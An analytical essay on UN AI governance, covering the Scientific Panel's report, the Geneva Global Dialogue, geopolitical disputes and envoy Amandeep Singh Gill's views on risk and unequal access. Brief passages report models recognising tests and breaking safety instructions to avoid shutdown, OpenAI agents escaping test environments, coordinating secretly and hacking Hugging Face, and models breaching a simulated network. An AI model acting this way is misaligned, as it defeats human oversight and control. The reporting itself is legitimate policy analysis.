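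Its main theme is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act on AI but may be too late by the time they have it. The members cited test scores to show the speed of change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and the members expected agents to manage tasks of several days "soon". By November the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest tasks at 27 hours of skilled human work, or more than three working days.

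The Panel also explained why such scores are hard to interpret. A model may have memorised published answers, and many tests have become too easy to separate a strong model from a stronger one. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and choose much of what they show to governments. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in laboratory experiments some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members concluded that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

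Their figures also show how concentrated AI development is. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent. Private companies made 91 per cent of the notable models, so they made most of the decisions about safeguards and release.

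The members stressed that the benefits of AI depend on how people use it. They described an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints did 127 per cent better. The chatbot group underperformed in a later assessment, but the hint-based tutor reduced this harm. The evidence on jobs was also mixed. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, but Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

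The members said they could not yet tell whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, or how much it helps terrorists make biological weapons. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about which ones work.

The haste shows in places. The members wrote that AI developers "reportedly" use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, but they cited a post by Google's chief executive about his own company. In the executive summary, new kinds of work account for over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018, with no country named, while in the body of the report the figure is roughly 60 per cent and is for the United States. Neither slip affects the main findings, but wider consultation with outside experts was to come only after publication.

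In the UN press release (2026), Gill called the report's findings on inequality "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Independently verified" goes too far, because the Panel's job was to weigh existing studies and it did not repeat them. The members also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for permanent talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, a subject in which the Panel's secretariat had an interest. This is close to a recommendation, and it favours the institution that supports the Panel, though it may well be right and nothing suggests that Gill's staff supplied the idea.

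### The other report that Bengio chairs

The UN presented the preliminary report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Bengio already led another one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which had come out in February.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | Countries at the Bletchley summit of 2023 |
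| Membership | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | Over 100 contributing experts, advised by nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Secretariat | UN staff, coordinated by Gill | UK AI Security Institute |

The Panel relied on the safety report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the difficulty of validating safety. Bengio heads both, which should prevent needless contradictions but also makes agreement between them weaker confirmation than it would be from two separate groups.

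The Panel's report adds breadth, covering farming, schools, children's rights and languages that AI systems handle badly. One example was a machine translation into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A government that wants to know how dangerous the most advanced models are will probably learn more from the safety report, but the Panel's report is more useful to a health ministry deciding whether to buy a chatbot.

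### Two days in Geneva

Estonia's and El Salvador's ambassadors to the UN, Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar wanted the meeting to spark "AI's San Francisco moment", an allusion to the 1945 conference that founded the UN.

Attendance counts differ. The co-chairs' summary, as described in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, listed more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, gave more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, the Dialogue was far larger than the G7 or OECD meetings on AI.

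Guterres opened the meeting by calling for worldwide controls on AI and warning about "killer robots", according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. He also pressed for wider access to the technology. The other recurring subjects were computing infrastructure, skills, human rights and child protection.

Governments negotiated no declaration and made no joint commitments. The main product was the co-chairs' 18-page summary, released on 8 September, which listed four areas of "emerging convergence". The first was that AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second was that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Few governments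 would dispute either point, and neither includes a specific action to take next.

The three legal scholars who wrote for EJIL: Talk! looked for common ground in the governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law, but the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China (the developing countries' bloc) did not mention human rights. The scholars concluded that a rights-based approach divides governments. But leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and all these countries had accepted the subject as a topic for the Dialogue in 2025. The scholars thought universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, was the one theme that might produce real commitments. They found little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security.

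Joris de Mooij of New York University was more hopeful. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), he argued that the UN's advantage is its universal membership and political legitimacy. Universal membership also makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. He singled out child protection as a theme to build on, and thought the work between the two meetings would determine whether broad attendance leads to political agreement. Both he and the scholars found that the forum works as a meeting place, but that it is not yet clear whether it can settle anything.

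### The case against the UN effort

The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected central control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In the February debate, his colleague Lauren Lovelace said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, as AP (2026) reported. She also complained that the UN had not chosen the Panel transparently, and promised to work with "like-minded nations" instead.

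The fear of lost authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, under which neither body can make rules. China and Russia together supplied three of the panel's 40 experts. Authoritarian governments could still use such a forum to normalize their ideas about state control of information, but American absence would make that easier. Justified or not, the refusal hurts the UN, because most of the computing power for advanced AI is in the United States and controlled by American companies.

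China has backed the UN bodies and is also building its own organisation. It voted for the Panel and urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's short report *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). That membership is small compared with the 117 states that voted for the Panel, but if the new organisation offers training, models or computing power, developing countries may find it more useful than a UN forum with no budget for them.

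Western governments have alternatives too. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park brought together the United States, China and the leading AI companies, and led to the safety report. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 focused more on investment and development, and in Paris the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. In the summer of 2026, a group of advanced economies made commitments on child safety and discussed sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

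Several countries also set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley. Technical staff at Britain's institute test advanced models, often with the developers' cooperation. These tests provide the kind of evidence the Scientific Panel needs but cannot produce itself. Someone worried mainly about dangerous models could reasonably conclude that one well-staffed institute does more good than a two-day meeting of 163 delegations.

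However, these efforts exclude most countries or give them little say. The Panel's members described the summits, the standards bodies and the network of safety institutes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Small foreign ministries can hardly follow them all, and the UN has added two more. It avoided adding a third in December 2025, when the General Assembly reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society, its older process on digital policy, and left AI governance to the Panel and the Dialogue.

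Gill replies to critics that the UN offers 193 states a common platform, while regulation remains a sovereign decision. This answers Washington's charge of overreach well, but not the charge that a forum without powers changes little, because it concedes that the forum has no powers. If national governments make every decision, the platform matters only when it changes what they decide, and after one meeting there is no clear case of that. A shared assessment could still help a country without its own experts to question a supplier or draft a law. But such effects would be slow and hard to trace to Geneva, and they would do little to restrain the companies that build the most advanced systems.

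### What 2027 will decide

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's first full report is due in time to inform it. Its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities, which the first Dialogue's co-chairs did not have to do. Their text will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms, although the experts' appointments run until February 2029.

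Guterres, who has backed this work since before Gill became his envoy, leaves office at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argued in November that the choice of his successor is critical. ODET will remain after he leaves because the Assembly approved it, but Guterres appointed Gill, and the next Secretary-General can keep or replace him.

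## What he says about AI risk and unequal access

Gill has no vote in any of these bodies, so much of his influence depends on what he says in public. Since 2022 he has repeatedly voiced fears that AI will deceive people, concentrate wealth and power in a few companies and leave most countries behind. He later put more emphasis on cyberattacks and energy use, but he has said very little about human extinction.

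### From delusion to "systemic risk"

In a February 2023 podcast, Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), he called AI a mirror that makes people ask what is real and who is trying to delude them. He thought a debate about misuse alone would be incomplete, because governments also needed to steer investment and research towards good uses. In May, he explained in UN News' *‘Getting our act together’ on AI, and ensuring nobody’s left behind* (2023) why it was not too late to regulate AI.

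At the end of that month, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres responded in June that the world must take such warnings seriously but not let generative AI distract it from the damage digital technology was already doing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UN Secretary General recognises existential threat from AI*, welcomed his acknowledgement. Gill's own comments were about other dangers. In Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, he talked about jobs, disinformation, biased data and threats to democracy, and said that unwise and rushed deployment concerned him most.

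In July 2023 he told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that he took talk of conscious machines "with a pinch of salt" (*AI Won't Acquire Human-Like Consciousness Soon But Tech May Likely Be Misused*, 2023). He expected developers to "go where the money is", even if that meant delusion or pornography. Software can get round restrictions without being conscious, so his doubts about consciousness don't settle whether AI can be controlled. In September an Associated Press reporter asked what kept him up at night. He named false beliefs about what AI can do and the concentration of power in a few hands, but said he was "very optimistic" overall (Peltz, *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, 2023).

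By July 2024 he was more worried about rivalry between states. In TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he saw a brief opportunity to avoid a Cold War over AI, and compared it to the London disarmament talks of the mid-1950s, which he considered a missed chance to prevent the nuclear arms race. He wanted both voluntary and binding norms, and warned that voluntary commitments alone would widen the "accountability gap". He was optimistic partly because the United States and China had supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN, but in February 2026 the United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members.

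Just before India's AI summit in February 2026, Gill suggested that present harms and misuse by people worried him far more than loss of control over machines. "My worry really is not about robots taking over humanity," he said in NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*. He worried more that people would lose touch with one another, with themselves and with real problems such as climate change. He also expected AI to take many jobs in India's software companies and call centres.

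Gill described the risks in more detail on 15 May 2026, in a keynote by video to a conference at Seattle University. According to GeekWire (2026), he called AI a "relatively minor risk" for now but warned that it could become a "systemic risk". He said AI could soon get past cybersecurity defences and accelerate armed conflict, and that deepfakes and misinformation could leave people without a shared understanding of the facts. He called 2026 "especially seminal" because AI was moving from models and infrastructure to systems that carry out real tasks on their own. He cited Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from broad release because of cybersecurity concerns, as an example of the need for international governance.

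Gill also said that AI's demand for electricity was already threatening countries' net-zero targets, and that the burden of water, mining and hardware fell disproportionately on low-income countries. But he said AI could also make renewable power grids more efficient and speed up research on fusion and batteries. He complained of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few zip codes. He admitted that the UN had limited resources but said the alternative was to leave AI to market forces and geopolitical competition.

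### Was the risk "relatively minor"?

GeekWire quoted only those three words of his assessment, so it is unclear what he was comparing AI with. The phrase was defensible as a description of damage already done, since war, disease and climate change were plainly doing more harm in May 2026, but it was a poor guide to what AI systems could do. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute.

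More serious evidence came within two months. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the incident, citing a brief by the Scientific Panel. The article also says Australia's prime minister revealed in September that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a database of official health statistics.

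On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results do not show that the models could defeat an alert security team. But the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, low enough that an attacker could try many targets.

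Gill was therefore right that AI would soon threaten cybersecurity, but his phrase "relatively minor" was out of date within months. He had mostly warned about people misusing AI or governments misjudging it, whereas the OpenAI agents escaped their own developer's test environment, a small but real case of the loss of control he had played down in February.

### Too little about catastrophe, or too much?

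People who fear an AI catastrophe argue that governments must act before the evidence is complete, because an irreversible disaster leaves no chance to learn from mistakes. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. To people with these fears, Gill's approach looks complacent. He praised the Indian summit because "the aperture has widened from extreme risk to impact", a change they would see as a loss of focus.

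This criticism applies to Gill more than to some of his colleagues. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. That month the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also warned of an "existential risk", according to Gizmodo's *‘Handful of Men’ Have ‘Almost Unlimited Power’ Over AI*. The UN's news service had previewed the July Dialogue with a question about "catastrophic harm" in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026).

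Others make the opposite complaint, that such talk draws attention away from harms people already suffer. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made a moderate version of this argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It said it took long-term risks seriously, but thought "superintelligence" received outsized attention while highly capable existing models already needed urgent governance. Gill's priorities are close to this view.

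Both sides want outside testing and incident reports, which would help with a biased welfare algorithm as well as with an agent that escapes its test environment. They disagree most over whether governments should slow or stop the development of the most advanced models, and Gill has not called for either in any of these interviews. He prefers to appeal to evidence, and told UN News (2026) in April that the Dialogue's policy discussions would be "science and evidence-based". That should satisfy people who distrust hype, but it does not help those who expect AI to cause harm before there is enough evidence to act on.

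### War and the Security Council

In Seattle, Gill said AI risked "lowering the threshold of conflict", confusing accountability under international humanitarian law and causing escalation nobody could control. Leaders may use force more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. When software picks a target and the strike kills civilians, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer can each blame someone else. If two armies rely on systems that react within seconds, a false alarm could turn into an exchange of fire before anyone can check it.

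He had warned about escalation in the Carnegie Council podcast in 2023, when he also said that "time is of the essence" in the talks on autonomous weapons. In the NDTV interview he said that the world was not ready for an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that autonomous weapons might be an exception. He said that weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human involvement "should be avoided". This is firmer than his position as chair, when he had to keep several options open, including a ban. But Guterres has opposed such weapons since 2018 and wants a ban, and as his envoy Gill has little room to disagree in public.

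Gill said in 2023 that military and security issues were "no longer my remit", and Guterres has usually spoken for the Secretariat at the Security Council. Guterres opened the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, according to the Council's record. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported that China's delegate said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the US delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people. The outside briefers were Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

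The UN Security Council heard from Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford in December 2024. Envoy's *Security Council Confronts AI* listed Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford as briefers for the September 2025 debate. Speakers at that debate called AI a "double-edged sword" whose misuse could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Gill did not brief the Council at either meeting.

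On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of the most advanced AI systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes knowledge with harmful cyber, biological and chemical uses easier to obtain. Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation described China's position as the opposite of Washington's. Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, the Council can discuss military AI and make binding decisions, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

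On 24 November Guterres again spoke for the Secretariat, at a debate on technology and conflict. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, shared methods for verifying risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called connecting AI to nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeated his demand for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

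India wanted human oversight of AI in war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). According to People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, and objected to "technological barriers" and to stretching the idea of national security too far. Guterres called for oversight of the companies building AI systems, which went well beyond the exchange of experience that Gill usually recommends.

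### Why he puts access first

Gill argues that taking part in AI governance talks is of little use to a country that lacks computing power, data and skilled people. Its officials cannot test a supplier's claims, adapt a model to local languages or judge which rules would suit their economy. As he described it to TIME, someone else ends up deciding "this is good for you". He told Cheney (2026), in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, that many governments also fear being left behind. He conveyed their mood by saying, "We missed the first industrial revolution, the second one, the third one."

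The argument is stronger for skills than for computing power. Most countries regulate aircraft and medicines they do not make, but they need inspectors and pharmacists who understand them. A government could write sensible rules on AI without owning a large data centre, though it would still depend on foreign companies for AI services, and those companies could raise prices or withdraw them.

Gill's best-known statistic is that Africa has fewer than 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI models. According to Zheng (2025), in *Intl forum seeks to address AI divide during WAIC 2025*, he used it in Shanghai in July 2025, along with the claim that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. He gave no source for either figure. Ten months later, GeekWire reported a narrower version of the statistic, covering only processors available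 to researchers and developers for training models on local-language data.

The broad version is doubtful. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, announced plans to install about 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa that year. Installing even half of them would bring the continent's total above 1,000. The narrow version may be true, but nobody can verify it without a source or a definition of "available". The inequality is still real. In the Scientific Panel's count of large AI clusters, institutions outside the United States and China have only about a tenth of the computing power.

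Zheng also reported that Gill said 180 countries were outside the major AI governance initiatives. The Advisory Body had counted 118 that belonged to none of the seven it examined, so Gill or Zheng may have confused the two numbers.

### Training, open models and the Indian example

Gill's remedies have changed less than his account of the risks. In 2023 he proposed "data commons" for health, education, farming and the green transition, in which countries would pool datasets, computing infrastructure and trained staff. He cited an estimate that work on the UN's development goals needed 3.5 million more data scientists. The idea has since become a network of training centres, which India was leading with 14 other countries by February 2026.

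In Shanghai that July he set three priorities for capacity-building, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). Countries should train people first, turn the experience of developing countries that have built data centres into guides to budgets, technology and suppliers, and start with projects that bring quick results, such as MAZU, a Chinese early warning tool for disasters. The guides could be especially useful, since a small ministry buying its first data centre is at a disadvantage against an experienced seller.

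He also wants countries to adapt open-source models instead of building their own from nothing. In an interview with the Indian news agency ANI, *UN Envoy* (2026), he recommended starting with local-language data and said the most relevant models were those with 50 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which he called small. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so two high-end processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. Training one is much harder and takes far more computing than adapting a finished model. Meta reported using about 1.7 million processor-hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 2023. A thousand such processors would need about ten weeks of continuous work, so even by Gill's figure Africa could train one such model if everyone shared the processors.

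Gill's office promotes such models as "digital public goods", meaning open software, data and AI systems that anyone can use and adapt for development. It published a report on the idea in June 2026 with United Nations University Macau and the Asian Development Bank, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources* (2026).

Open models carry a risk that Gill did not address in the ANI interview. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the same kind of tuning that teaches a model Swahili can also remove its safeguards. His preference for smaller models partly addresses this risk, because they are usually less capable of serious harm than the largest ones. But small models keep improving, so their size does not reliably limit the harm they can do. To address the risk more fully, he would need to say who should test a model before release and which results should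 block the release. Without that, his support for open models is hard to reconcile with his warning in Seattle about cyberattacks.

His remedies also include digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies can build services. His model is India, where he told NDTV "there is trust in that system". He also praised Bhashini, an Indian project that lets farmers consult AI in their own languages. Such systems can supply the data and users that AI services need, but not the processors.

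India's record is more mixed than his praise suggests. Some poor families lost food rations when the national identity system failed to recognise them, and in 2018 the Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of the system. Gill's office worked with the UN Development Programme on safeguards against such dangers for countries that build similar systems.

### The Global Fund for AI

The most expensive remedy is the fund that governments postponed in the Compact. Guterres responded to their request with report A/79/966, *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building*. Gill told ANI that the options were a global fund of up to $3 billion for the 80 or 90 countries most at risk of being left behind, and a network of capacity-building centres. He had said in Shanghai the year before that the support would cover computing, data, talent, policies and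 practical uses.

Split evenly, $3 billion would give each country $33 million to $38 million. That could pay for training, datasets and a modest shared computing centre, but not for clusters comparable to those of the large AI companies. Gill put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, over 300 times the fund. Raising even $3 billion would be difficult, because contributions are voluntary and Gill's office had raised only a few million dollars that way before 2025.

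In *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first*, Gill (2026) wrote in July that nobody should judge the network of centres by comparing its funding with the vast sums invested in AI. He is right that training and shared experience can achieve a good deal cheaply. But they cannot replace processors, and he has made the lack of processors his main example of inequality. When he described the fund in February, he said he hoped governments, companies and philanthropists would support it, but he named no one who had pledged money.
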